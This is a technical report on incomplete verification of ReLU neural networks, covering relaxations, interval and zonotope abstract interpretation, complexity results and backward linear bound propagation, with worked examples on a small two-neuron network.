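# Incomplete verification of neural networks by linear programming, semidefinite relaxation and abstract interpretation

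## What an incomplete verifier proves and what its answers mean

Neural network verification means proving mathematically that a trained network has a stated property on every input in a region. The region usually contains infinitely many inputs, so a verifier (a program that attempts such proofs) has to reason about all of them together. Some verifiers do this exactly. An incomplete verifier reduces the computation by replacing the network with a simpler object whose possible outputs include every real output of the network, and perhaps others. If the simpler object has the property, the network has it too. If it does not, the network may also lack the property, or the violation may come only from the extra outputs, so the verifier answers "unknown".

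There are several ways to build the replacement. Linear programming optimises a linear function under linear constraints. Semidefinite relaxation adds constraints on the products of neuron values, collected in a matrix. Abstract interpretation, which comes from the analysis of computer programs, passes whole sets of values through the network layer by layer. The methods differ considerably in how much computation they need and how much they overestimate the range of possible outputs, but the reasoning from their results to a conclusion about the network is the same.

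### Networks and properties

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers. Each layer maps its input vector x to f(Ax + b), where A is a matrix of weights, b is a vector of constants (the biases) and f is an activation function. In the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) uses this notation and reserves the name "ReLU network" for networks in which every f is either the identity or ReLU(z) = max(0, z), applied to each coordinate separately. The number z that enters a neuron's ReLU is its pre-activation. If z is positive, the neuron is active and outputs z; if z is negative, the neuron is inactive and outputs zero.

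A property (or specification) consists of a region X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs. As Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, put it, verification means showing that

x ∈ X implies f(x) ∈ Y.

This form leaves out much of what people want from a network. Nobody can write down, in mathematics, which images show a dog, and Bollig remarks that anyone who could would probably no longer need the network. What one can write down is a condition on how the output behaves near an image whose label is already known. This is local robustness: no input within distance ε of a given input x₀ changes class. If the correct class is c, and the network assigns an input to the class with the largest output, then

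X = { x : ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε } and Y = { y : y_c > y_j for every other class j }.

Distance is usually measured by the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single coordinate, or the ℓ2 norm, which is the Euclidean length of the whole change. With ℓ∞, the region is a box, which linear inequalities describe exactly.

For each wrong class j, the margin is m_j(x) = y_c(x) − y_j(x). The network is robust on X exactly when the minimum of m_j over X is positive for every j, so a ten-class classifier needs nine lower bounds. Since the margin is a linear function of the outputs, a verifier can append it to the network as one more layer with weights +1 and −1, and bound that layer's output. This is convenient, and it can also give a tighter bound than bounding the two outputs separately. For example, if y_c ranges over [1, 3] and y_j over [0, 2], the ranges overlap, so separate bounds can't prove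 that the margin is positive. Yet the margin may equal 1 at every input if the two outputs rise and fall together.

Properties outside image classification often have this one-number form from the start. The best-known early benchmark is a set of 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) used these networks in *Reluplex* to test the verifier of that name. One property requires the network's score for the advisory "clear of conflict" to be at most 1,500 whenever an intruder aircraft is at least 55,947.691 feet away and much slower than the network's own aircraft.

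### A network small enough to solve by hand

A network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output is enough to compare the methods on. The inputs x1 and x2 each range over [−1, 1], and

z1 = x1 + x2, z2 = x1 − x2,

a1 = ReLU(z1), a2 = ReLU(z2),

y = a1 + a2.

The property to prove is "y is at most 2.5". We can check this by splitting the input square according to the signs of z1 and z2. Within each part, both ReLUs have a fixed state, so y is linear and its extremes lie at the part's corners.

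| Part of the square | Active neurons | Formula for y | Range of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 ≥ \|x2\| | both | 2·x1 | 0 to 2 |
| x2 ≥ \|x1\| | first only | x1 + x2 | 0 to 2 |
| −x2 ≥ \|x1\| | second only | x1 − x2 | 0 to 2 |
| x1 ≤ −\|x2\| | neither | 0 | 0 |

The four parts cover the square, so y always lies in [0, 2]. Along the line x2 = 0, y equals 2·x1 as x1 goes from 0 to 1, so y takes every value in [0, 2] and this is its exact range. The property therefore holds with a margin of 0.5. The maximum occurs along the whole edge x1 = 1, where the two neurons contribute 1 + x2 and 1 − x2, which add up to 2.

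### What testing and attacks can settle

Testing many inputs, the obvious alternative to proof, covers only a negligible fraction of the possible perturbed images. For a 28-by-28 greyscale image and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, each pixel can change by about three of the 255 grey levels in either direction, which gives up to 7⁷⁸⁴ (more than 10⁶⁶²) distinct images around one original.

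Attacks search more cleverly for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that the network misclassifies them. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) names two standard attacks, the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent. The fast gradient sign method computes how the margin changes with each input coordinate, then takes a single step that moves every coordinate by ε in the direction that reduces the margin. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps, and whenever a step leaves the region, it moves the point back to the nearest point in the region. Users commonly repeat the search from several random starting points.

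On the small network, the search looks for inputs that increase y. At the starting point (0.2, 0.1), both neurons are active and y = 0.4. There y depends only on x1, so the search moves x1 to the edge of the square and reaches y = 2. At (−0.5, 0.1), both neurons are inactive and the gradient is zero, so the search stays at y = 0. The same happens from any starting point in a quarter of the square. The search from the first point refutes the false property "y is at most 1.9", because anyone can run the network on the input it found and get an output of 2. The search from the second point finds no violation, although violations exist.

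Only a successful attack is conclusive. For the true property "y is at most 2.5", every start fails, and a single failed run looks the same as the failed run against the false property. More starting points make a missed counterexample less likely, and that may be good evidence for many engineering purposes, but no number of starts gives a proof. Sälzer and Lange (2022) state in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* that attack methods and testing cannot guarantee the absence of errors.

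### The price of an exact answer

We can verify a network as in the table above, by enumerating the states of the ReLUs and solving each case. Fixing the states makes the network linear, so each case is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. But Katz and colleagues point out that n neurons can give 2ⁿ cases, which is about 10⁹⁰ for the 300 neurons in each ACAS Xu network. The ReLUs alone cause this growth. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that for networks with only identity activations, every such verification question is a single linear program.

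Better algorithms can skip many cases, but there is strong reason to think that none can avoid the explosion on every network. Katz and colleagues argued that deciding whether a network has an input that satisfies given linear constraints on its inputs and outputs is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers come with a certificate that a computer can check quickly. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a fast algorithm for any one of them would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP.

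The argument translates 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which demands that at least one of three true-or-false statements hold, and the question is whether some assignment meets all the clauses at once. Each variable becomes an input that should be 0 or 1. The expression 1 − x computes "not x". For a clause with literals q1, q2 and q3, the expression

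1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3)

equals 1 if at least one literal is 1, and 0 if none is. The output neuron adds up the clauses. With n clauses, the output can reach n only if some assignment meets every clause, so a program that could always decide what the network can output would also decide 3-SAT.

Inputs are real numbers, however, so the proof must rule out values such as 0.5. Katz and colleagues added a small sub-network to do this, but Sälzer and Lange showed that every input between 0 and 1 passes its test. Their replacement computes ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. They also repaired the proof that the problem is in NP. The original certificate was a violating input, with no argument that it could be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use the on-or-off state of each ReLU and solve the linear program that remains. With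 these repairs the theorem holds, even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, like the small network above. That network is easy because it has only two ReLUs, and the problem is solvable in polynomial time when the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit.

Finding a violation is NP-complete. Proving that no violation exists is the complementary problem, which Bollig classes as coNP-complete, although summaries often say that "verification is NP-complete". The difference matters in practice because a violation always has a short certificate, whereas computer scientists generally expect that some true properties have no short proof in any format.

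*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that approximating a ReLU network's maximum within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee, for every ReLU network, an upper bound at most twice the true maximum, or even a thousand times it. The paper also shows that simple enumeration methods, whose running time grows exponentially with the number of inputs, are essentially the best possible under the Exponential Time Hypothesis (roughly, the conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time).

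These theorems concern the worst case, and trained networks may be much easier to verify. Reluplex proved several properties of the ACAS Xu networks because many of their ReLUs did not need case-splitting. The theorems rule out a method that is fast and exact on every network. An incomplete verifier is fast but leaves some cases undecided.

### Why a proof carries over and a failure does not

Let R be the set of outputs the network produces on the region X, U the set of unsafe outputs, and S the set the verifier computes. The verifier must guarantee only that S contains R. The set S, or the easier optimisation problem used to compute it, is called a relaxation of the network.

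Suppose S and U have no point in common. For any input x in X, the output f(x) is in R and therefore in S, so it is not in U. Hence no input in X violates the property. The proof is valid no matter how S was computed or how much larger than R it is.

If S and U do share a point p, p may lie in the part of S that the network never reaches. The small network shows why S alone cannot settle whether the property holds. Suppose a relaxation gives S = [0, 3]. This set contains 2.7, which violates both "y is at most 2.5" and "y is at most 1.5", yet the first property is true of the network and the second is false.

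In terms of numbers, a relaxation gives an upper bound u on the true maximum M of the output, while any input that someone tries gives a lower bound, because the network really attains that value:

y(x) ≤ M ≤ u.

Attacks find values y(x) that bound the true maximum M from below, while relaxations compute an upper bound u. A threshold above u is proved, a threshold below some y(x) is refuted, and anything in between is undecided. (For margins, where the danger is a value that is too small, the two bounds swap roles.) The distance u − M is the relaxation gap. In the small network M = 2, so a method proves "y is at most 2.5" exactly when its gap is no more than 0.5. A threshold of 2.01 would require a gap of 0.01 or less, while a threshold of 10 would allow a gap as large as 8. Whether a verifier succeeds therefore depends on the slack in the property as much as on the quality of the method,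 and a network that satisfies the property by a wide margin is easier to certify than one that only just satisfies it.

### Proved, violated, unknown

A verifier that follows this logic can return three answers for an instance, which is one network with one property and one time limit. It returns "proved" if it computes a set S that avoids U. It returns "violated" if it finds a counterexample, an input in X on which the real network breaks the condition. Otherwise it returns "unknown".

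The relaxation can help in the search for counterexamples, since the worst point it allows usually comes with a candidate input. Running the network on that input shows whether the counterexample is real. If the relaxation with S = [0, 3] attains its value of 3 at x = (1, 0), the network's actual output there is 1 + 1 = 2. This is within the limit of 2.5, so the candidate is spurious and the answer remains unknown. If the actual output had been above 2.5, the candidate would have been a genuine counterexample, however loose the relaxation.

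Some software and papers do not follow this usage. In the scheme of Liu and colleagues, a solver returns "holds", "violated" or "unknown", and they warn that a solver that overestimates the output set may return "violated" when the property holds. Meng and colleagues call that outcome a "false negative" and ask for further analysis of any negative result before anyone treats it as a real fault. This report uses the term "false alarm" for cases where the verifier fails to prove a true property and someone treats the failed proof as a violation. Answers from tools based on constraint solving are also easy to misread. These tools search for a violation, so "sat" (satisfiable) means that the property is false and "unsat" means that it is proved.

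Treating unknown results as decided distorts the counts. Suppose a verifier proves 60 of 100 test images robust, an attack breaks 25, and 15 remain unknown. Then between 60 and 75 images are robust. Reporting 40 failures would count the 15 unknown images as broken, while reporting 75 successes would count them as safe.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it decides every instance. An incomplete verifier can still be sound, in which case its approximations may leave some properties undecided but never lead to false proofs. Complete verifiers can also leave instances undecided when their time is limited. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, ran eight complete verifiers on image classifiers at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.012. On 2,500 instances for ReLU networks trained on MNIST, a collection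 of handwritten digits, the five verifiers that run on CPUs together decided 1,913. Only 42 instances were decided by all five, and 587 were decided by none of them. Complete verifiers typically use branch and bound, which splits an undecided problem into cases and computes a bound for each, so an incomplete verifier inside them usually does most of the computation.

Soundness applies only to the function that the stated weights define, in exact real arithmetic, on the stated region X. It does not cover inputs slightly outside X or slightly different weights. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* shows that if each weight may vary within a box, however small, verification becomes complete for the existential theory of the reals, a class at least as hard as NP. This holds even for identity-only networks, which a linear program can handle when the weights are fixed.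 The program that runs on a device rounds its numbers, so a proof about the ideal function may not hold for that program. The verifier also rounds, and may contain ordinary bugs. König notes that even leading verifiers sometimes give different results for the same instance. If one reports a proof and another a valid counterexample, the proof is wrong, even if the method behind it is sound in theory.

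## Abstract interpretation: propagating intervals and zonotopes

Abstract interpretation passes a set of inputs through a network and encloses the result of each layer in a shape that a computer can store. Cousot and Cousot (1977), in *Abstract interpretation*, developed the theory for ordinary computer programs, to answer questions such as whether a program can ever divide by zero. They presented it as a unified approach to program analyses that had seemed unrelated.

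### Abstract elements and their transformers

An abstract element is a finite description of a set of values, and the set itself may be infinite. For instance, the pair of numbers (0, 2) can describe all real numbers from 0 to 2. If A is an abstract element, γ(A) denotes the concrete set that it stands for. An abstract domain is a family of such elements (all boxes, say) with a rule, known as a transformer, for each operation that a program performs. The transformer f# for an operation f turns one abstract element into another, and it is sound if

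f(γ(A)) ⊆ γ(f#(A)) for every A.

In words, whatever f produces from a value in γ(A) must lie in the new set.

If the transformer for each operation is sound, so is their composition. Suppose a network applies f and then g, and both have sound transformers. For inputs in γ(A), the values after f lie in γ(f#(A)). The values after g therefore lie in g(γ(f#(A))), which is contained in γ(g#(f#(A))) because g# is sound. The same argument applies to any number of operations, so a designer has to prove soundness only once for each type of operation to cover every network built from those types. To verify a property, the program starts from an element that contains the input region X, applies the transformers in order, and checks whether the final set lies inside the set of acceptable outputs Y.

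How much the sets overshoot depends on their shape. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with the map y1 = 2·x1 − x2, y2 = x2 and the four input points (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). At these points y1 equals −1, 1, −1 and 2, so the property y1 ≥ −2 holds. The smallest box around the points is [0, 2] × [1, 3]. It includes the corner (0, 3), where y1 = −3, so an analysis with boxes can't prove the property. The smallest polygon around the points excludes that corner and gives y1 ≥ −1. In higher dimensions, however, the polygon becomes a polyhedron, whose description can grow very quickly over successive layers.

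Polyhedra are a standard domain for ordinary programs, but Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, consider them poorly suited to neural networks, which have far more nonlinear steps than most programs and usually no loops. The absence of loops makes one part of the analysis easier, because a feed-forward network needs only a single pass. To analyse a loop, an analyser has to find a set that another pass through the loop doesn't enlarge, and part of Cousot and Cousot's theory deals with approximating that set when repeated passes never reach it.

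The web page *Abstract Interpretation* explains that undecidability rules out a complete tool for programs in general. A complete tool is possible for ReLU networks, where the only obstacle is the amount of computation required.

### Intervals

Interval analysis, which machine-learning papers often call interval bound propagation, stores a lower bound l and an upper bound u for each neuron. The abstract element for a layer is a box with centre c = (l + u)/2 and radius r = (u − l)/2. For an affine layer z = Wx + b, the new box has

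centre Wc + b and radius |W|·r,

where |W| is the matrix W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. This is right because a change of at most r_j in input j moves output i by at most |W_ij|·r_j, and in the worst case all these movements have the same sign. For a ReLU, the bounds [l, u] become [max(0, l), max(0, u)], since ReLU never decreases.

Interval propagation takes two matrix-vector products per affine layer, one for the centre and one for the radius, while running the network on a single input takes one. Bounding the output over an entire region therefore takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

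For the small network, the input box has centre (0, 0) and radius (1, 1). Both rows of |W| are (1, 1), so z1 and z2 each have centre 0 and radius 2:

z1 ∈ [−2, 2], z2 ∈ [−2, 2],

a1 ∈ [0, 2], a2 ∈ [0, 2],

y ∈ [0, 4].

The true range is [0, 2], so the relaxation gap at the upper end is 2 and the property "y is at most 2.5" stays unknown. The bounds on z1, z2, a1 and a2 are all exact. Each neuron can reach 2, but the two can't do so together, because z1 = z2 = 2 would need x1 = 2, which is outside the input square. The box records the range of each neuron separately, so it still includes this impossible combination.

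The same loss occurs in a much smaller calculation, x − x for x in [0, 1], which Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) use as an example in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*. The result is always 0, but interval arithmetic computes [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1]. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) build every ReLU network from a few elementary operations, of which only copying a value loses precision. The smallest box around the pairs (x, x), which lie on a diagonal line, is a full square. In the small network, each input feeds both hidden neurons, so the analysis copies both inputs in the first layer.

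### Zonotopes

A zonotope keeps the connection between neurons that share inputs. It describes each variable by an affine form

α0 + α1·e1 + … + αp·ep,

in which α0 is the centre, the other α's are fixed coefficients, and the noise symbols e1, …, ep each range over [−1, 1]. Different variables may use the same symbols. The range of one variable is α0 plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its other coefficients. A box is the special case in which no two variables share a symbol, so an ℓ∞ region is exactly a zonotope.

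Affine layers lose nothing. A weighted sum of affine forms is another affine form, and the coefficients of a shared symbol add up or cancel. In the small network, x1 = e1 and x2 = e2, so

z1 = e1 + e2 and z2 = e1 − e2.

z1 and z2 each still range over [−2, 2], but the pair (z1, z2) covers only the diamond |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2, which has half the area of the interval box and is exactly the set the network produces. If the network added z1 and z2, the zonotope would give 2·e1 and the exact range [−2, 2], while intervals would give [−4, 4].

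ReLUs are where zonotopes lose precision. If l > 0, the affine form passes through unchanged, and if u ≤ 0, it becomes 0. An unstable neuron, with l < 0 < u, has no exact affine form, because its output bends at zero. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, worked out a replacement for their verifier DeepZ. On a graph of output against pre-activation, the ReLU runs flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then climbs to (u, u). An affine form with one extra noise symbol covers a parallelogram on this graph, with two vertical sides and two sides of some slope λ. For slopes from 0 to u/(u − l), the smallest parallelogram that encloses the ReLU has area (1 − λ)·u·(u − l), which shrinks as λ grows. For slopes from u/(u − l) to 1, the area is λ·(−l)·(u − l), which grows with λ. The minimum is therefore at λ = u/(u − l), where the upper side is the straight line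 from (l, 0) to (u, u) and the lower side passes through the origin. This gives the DeepZ rule

a = λ·z + μ + μ·e_new, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −u·l / (2(u − l)).

The new symbol e_new belongs to this neuron alone, and μ is half the height of the parallelogram.

Both neurons in the small network have l = −2 and u = 2, so λ = ½ and μ = ½:

a1 = ½·e1 + ½·e2 + ½ + ½·e3,

a2 = ½·e1 − ½·e2 + ½ + ½·e4,

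y = a1 + a2 = 1 + e1 + ½·e3 + ½·e4.

The symbol e2 cancels, so y ranges over 1 ± 2, or [−1, 3]. The upper bound drops from 4 to 3, but the lower bound also drops, from 0 to −1, even though a sum of two ReLUs can't be negative. This happens because the parallelogram for each neuron extends below zero, and the analysis adds the two negative amounts together. Since both [0, 4] and [−1, 3] contain every actual output, so does their intersection [0, 3], but this is still too wide to prove "y is at most 2.5".

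A different slope doesn't help. If both neurons use the same λ between 0 and ½, the range of y is [−2λ, 4 − 2λ], which matches the interval result at λ = 0 and the DeepZ result at λ = ½. Increasing λ between these values lowers both bounds equally, so the width stays at 4. Steeper slopes give [−2λ, 6λ], which is worse at both ends. Even if each neuron has its own slope, the upper bound never falls below 3. Minimising the area of each parallelogram is a sensible rule of thumb, but it doesn't account for how the next layer combines the neurons. Singh, Gehr and colleagues note that one could instead minimise the volume of the whole output zonotope, but they consider the computation required too great.

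Nor do zonotopes always give a range inside the interval range, even though they carry more information. Tsao (2024), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification by Abstract Interpretation*, works through a network with x1 in [1, 2], x2 in [2, 3] and

h1 = 0.8·x1 − 0.7·x2, h2 = 0.6·x1 + 0.5·x2, o = −ReLU(h1) + 0.4·ReLU(h2).

The property to verify is o ≥ 0.5. Intervals give [0.44, 1.08], which is too loose to prove it, while zonotopes give [0.544, 1.145], which is enough. Splitting on the sign of h1 shows that the true range is [0.64, 1.08], so intervals give the exact upper bound, but zonotopes give a tighter lower bound, and the property depends only on the lower bound. Running both and intersecting their bounds at each neuron improves precision with little extra computation.

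Tsao's slides also show that rounding can invalidate a bound. They round λ to 0.13 and give 0.1995 as the upper bound on the first ReLU's output, but the neuron outputs 0.2 at x = (2, 2). The error is harmless in this example. DeepZ guards against such errors by storing each coefficient as a small interval and rounding its ends outwards.

DeepZ handles sigmoid and tanh similarly. For an S-shaped activation f like these, it takes the smaller of the slopes f′(l) and f′(u) and draws a side of the parallelogram with that slope through each endpoint of the curve. Unlike the ReLU parallelogram, this one stays between f(l) and f(u).

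Zonotope analysis slows down as the number of noise symbols grows. A 28-by-28 image starts with 784 of them, and every unstable neuron adds another. Each affine layer multiplies its weight matrix by the coefficients of each symbol, so a zonotope with 2,000 symbols requires about 2,000 matrix-vector products, compared with two for intervals. A larger input region makes more neurons unstable, which makes the analysis both slower and less precise.

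### What AI2 and DeepZ verified

Gehr and colleagues built AI2, which they describe as the first sound and scalable analyser for deep networks. At the time, verifiers based on constraint solvers often took hours on simple fully connected networks, and no sound analyser handled convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. AI2 rewrites each layer as affine maps with conditions attached. A convolution becomes one large matrix that repeats the filter weights. A ReLU becomes two cases for each neuron, one that leaves the value unchanged and one that sets it to zero. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small patch, becomes one case for each position where that value might be. One abstract transformer for conditional affine maps can therefore handle all three types of layer.

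One example in the AI2 paper is an image of the digit 8, in which the 84 brightest pixels may each become brighter. With 64-bit numbers, this allows more than 10¹¹⁵⁴ images. A single zonotope describes this set exactly, and one run of AI2 proved that a convolutional network classifies every image in it as 8. In another example, AI2 proved that the fast gradient sign method can't find an adversarial example near a particular image of a 0, at any strength up to 0.3, on a network with a defence against attacks. This is much weaker than local robustness at radius 0.3, because the attack tries only images along a single line. The full evaluation used 20 networks, the largest with 53,000 neurons.

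AI2's weak point was its generic treatment of ReLU. It split a zonotope into two cases and then joined the halves into one shape, and Singh, Gehr and colleagues found this join slow and imprecise. DeepZ avoids the join by using the closed formula above. On a fully connected network with 610 hidden units, DeepZ proved more properties than AI2 in less time. It matched the precision of Fast-Lin, a verifier that propagates linear bounds, and ran up to 2.5 times as fast.

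For larger networks, Singh, Gehr and colleagues took the first 100 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, and allowed ten minutes for each run. These are their results for the largest networks:

| Network | Hidden units | ℓ∞ radius | Properties proved | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 34,688 | 0.1 | 97% | 5 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79% | 7 s |
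| MNIST, convolutional | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 17 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 133 s |
| MNIST, residual | 71,650 | 0.1 | 95% | 29 s |
| CIFAR10, convolutional | 62,464 | 0.006 | 50% | 39 s |

These were impressive figures for 2018, but all of the networks in the table were trained with DiffAI, which uses abstract interpretation to make networks easier to verify. The figures are therefore weak evidence about networks with ordinary training. The CIFAR10 radius is also small, about 1.5 steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale.

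### Star sets and current tools

A star set extends the zonotope by allowing more general constraints on its coefficients. It consists of all points

c + α1·v1 + … + αp·vp such that Cα ≤ d,

where c is a centre, v1, …, vp are fixed direction vectors, and the matrix C and vector d list linear inequalities on α. A zonotope is a star set whose only constraints are −1 ≤ αi ≤ 1. Affine layers are again exact, because they move c and the v's and leave the constraints alone.

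At an unstable ReLU, an exact analysis splits the star into a part with z ≥ 0 and a part with z ≤ 0, and repeated splits may produce exponentially many stars. An approximate analysis keeps one star, adds a new coefficient for the output a, and requires a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a ≤ λ·(z − l), with the same λ as in DeepZ. The constraint a ≥ 0 excludes the negative values that a zonotope would allow. However, finding a neuron's exact range over the star requires solving a linear program, whereas a zonotope only requires adding up absolute values.

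Verification tools still use intervals, zonotopes and star sets. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA, offers intervals and zonotopes among its domains. CORA, a MATLAB toolbox from the Technical University of Munich, uses zonotopes and polynomial zonotopes, which generalise them to curved shapes. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, relies mainly on star sets. Singh, Laurel and colleagues also list DeepPoly, which keeps linear upper and lower bounds for each neuron. They report that domains designed for neural networks have scaled to networks with up to a million neurons or more than 100 layers.

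### Which functions intervals can certify

Whether intervals can prove a property depends on how a network computes its function as well as on the function itself. Suppose we add one more neuron to the small network and output

y′ = 2 − ReLU(2 − y).

On the input square y never exceeds 2, so y′ = y and the function is unchanged. Interval analysis still gives y ∈ [0, 4]. It then bounds 2 − y by [−2, 2], ReLU(2 − y) by [0, 2], and y′ by [0, 2], which is the exact range. Interval analysis now proves that y′ is at most 2.5. However, we had to know the true maximum to set the cap correctly, and a lower cap would have changed the function.

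Baader and colleagues proved that a suitable network always exists. Let f be a continuous function on a closed and bounded region, and let δ be any positive number. Then some ReLU network n has the following property: for every box B in the region, if the true range of f on B is [l, u], the interval output n#(B) satisfies

[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ n#(B) ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ].

The same network n works for every box, including single-point boxes, so n also approximates f to within δ.

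The construction cuts the graph of f into horizontal slices of height δ/2 and approximates each slice by a small network. Each network is a sum of "bumps", functions that equal 1 on a box in a fine grid and fall to 0 just outside it. A cap like the one above keeps the interval output of each slice between 0 and 1 before scaling. For a given input box, this output is exactly 1 for slices well below the range of f and exactly 0 for slices well above it, so only two slices at each end of the range can add error. Each adds at most δ/2, for a total of δ at each end.

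For f(x) = −x³ + 3x with five slices, δ is 8/5. On the box [−1, 1], f ranges over [−2, 2], and interval analysis of the network n gives [−2, 6/5]. This interval misses some values of f, but the analysis is still sound because it only has to contain the outputs of n, which approximates f.

Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, extended the theorem from ReLU to a broad class of activation functions that they call squashable. Baader and colleagues conclude from their own version that if a network is accurate and a complete verifier can show that it is robust, then some other network is about as accurate and can be certified robust using intervals. But the theorem doesn't limit the size of that other network, and a grid with only two positions per pixel has about 10²³⁶ points for a 28-by-28 image. Baader and colleagues also offer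 no method for finding such a network by training.

Mirman and colleagues consider three points on a line, at −2, 0 and 2, with labels −1, +1 and −1. A network with one hidden layer can give the right sign at every distance less than 1 from each point. But they prove that no ReLU network, whatever its shape, can be verified to do this using intervals for all radii below 1.

A family of one-hidden-layer networks shows why both theorems can be true. For a steepness k ≥ 1, let

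g(x) = 1 − k·ReLU(x − t) − k·ReLU(−x − t), where t = 1 − 1/k.

This function equals 1 near zero, falls to 0 at x = −1 and x = 1, and is negative beyond, so it classifies all three regions correctly. On the interval [−ε, ε] around the middle point, with ε > t, each ReLU ranges over [0, ε − t]. Only one can be positive at a time, but interval propagation bounds g as if both could reach their maximum together, which gives a lower bound of 1 − 2k(ε − t). This is positive only if ε < 1 − 1/(2k), so intervals prove robustness up to radius 0.5 with k = 1 and up to 0.99 with k = 50. For any given radius below 1, intervals can prove the robustness of a steep enough network, but no single network can be verified this way for every radius below 1.

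The general proof has the same structure. If a network is correct at all radii below 1, its output must be 0 at both −1 and 1 by continuity. Mirman and colleagues prove that whenever a ReLU network takes the same value at two such points, the interval output for some interval strictly between them contains that value. So for some radius below 1, the interval output contains 0 and interval analysis cannot verify the network. Baader and colleagues' theorem permits an error of δ, and for any fixed radius δ can be smaller than the lowest value of the target function on the middle region. That lowest value shrinks to zero as the radius approaches 1, so no single δ works for all radii below 1.

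The other main result of Mirman and colleagues holds even when regions don't nearly touch, but it applies only to networks with one hidden layer. Put points at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with labels alternating between +1 and −1, and require the network to output exactly the label at each point. For a radius α of at most 1, interval analysis cannot prove any such network robust on ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points, which is nine points when α = 0.5. The network needs neurons that change the function's slope at every peak and trough. A neuron that switches on as x increases stays on for all larger x, so active neurons accumulate towards one end or the other. Their slopes largely cancel in the function, but their interval widths add up. This doesn't conflict with the existence theorems either, since those use deeper networks. According to Mirman and colleagues, the construction of Wang and colleagues needs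 only two hidden layers.

Mirman and colleagues offer their results as an explanation for the gap on CIFAR10 between certified accuracy, then about 60%, and ordinary accuracy, above 95%. The three-point theorem seems to me too weak to explain this gap.

A benchmark fixes one radius, and if that radius is less than half the distance between images of different classes, the regions don't touch and the theorem doesn't apply. The one-hidden-layer result is more relevant because it shows that interval certification can require extra depth even when the regions are well separated. Neither result addresses how hard it is to find good weights. Wang and colleagues showed that converting an arbitrary network into a form that intervals can certify is NP-hard, so in practice developers train for small interval bounds from the start.

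## Carrying linear bounds backwards through the network

Interval and zonotope methods carry sets of values forwards, so they have to enclose the output of each ReLU before they reach the network's output. Most current verifiers work backwards. They start from the quantity that the property concerns, usually a margin, and bound it by a linear expression in the neurons of each earlier layer in turn, until only the inputs remain. The sign of a neuron's coefficient determines whether the verifier uses an upper or a lower bound on that neuron's output. Researchers call this linear bound propagation, back-substitution, or linear relaxation based perturbation analysis (LiRPA).

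### Two lines for each neuron

Take an unstable neuron a = ReLU(z) whose pre-activation z has bounds l < 0 < u. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u):

a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Any straight line that stays above the graph is at least as high as this one at both ends, and therefore everywhere in between, so this is the single best upper line.

On the lower side there is a choice:

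a ≥ αz, for any α between 0 and 1.

If z ≥ 0, then αz ≤ z = a. If z < 0, then αz ≤ 0 = a. A slope above 1 would fail for positive z, and a slope below 0 would fail for negative z. No single α is best for every z, because the line with α = 0 is exact for inactive inputs but too low by z for active ones, while the line with α = 1 is exact for active inputs but too low by |z| for inactive ones.

Stable neurons need no approximation, because a equals z when l ≥ 0 and equals 0 when u ≤ 0.

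The DeepZ parallelogram from the previous section lies between the same upper line and the lower line with α = u/(u − l). Opposite sides of a zonotope are parallel, so if it keeps the best upper line, its lower line must have this slope. A pair of inequalities can use different slopes for the two lines.

### The backward pass

To compute a lower bound on a margin, a verifier takes these steps:

1. Write the margin as c·a + d, where a is the vector of outputs of the last hidden layer. This is exact.
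2. For each unstable neuron i, look at the sign of its coefficient c_i. If c_i is positive, replace a_i with its lower line α_i·z_i. If c_i is negative, replace a_i with its upper line. Replace stable neurons with z_i or 0. The result is a linear expression g·z + h that never exceeds the margin.
3. Replace z with Wa′ + b, where a′ is the output of the layer before. The new coefficients are Wᵀg and the new constant is h + g·b. This is exact as well.
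4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the expression contains only inputs, in the form w·x + v.
5. Minimise w·x + v over the input region.

Step 2 needs the sign rule because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. For an upper bound on the margin, the two lines swap roles and the last step maximises.

The last step has a closed formula. If the region contains every x within distance ε of x₀ in the ℓp norm, the minimum is

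w·x₀ + v − ε‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

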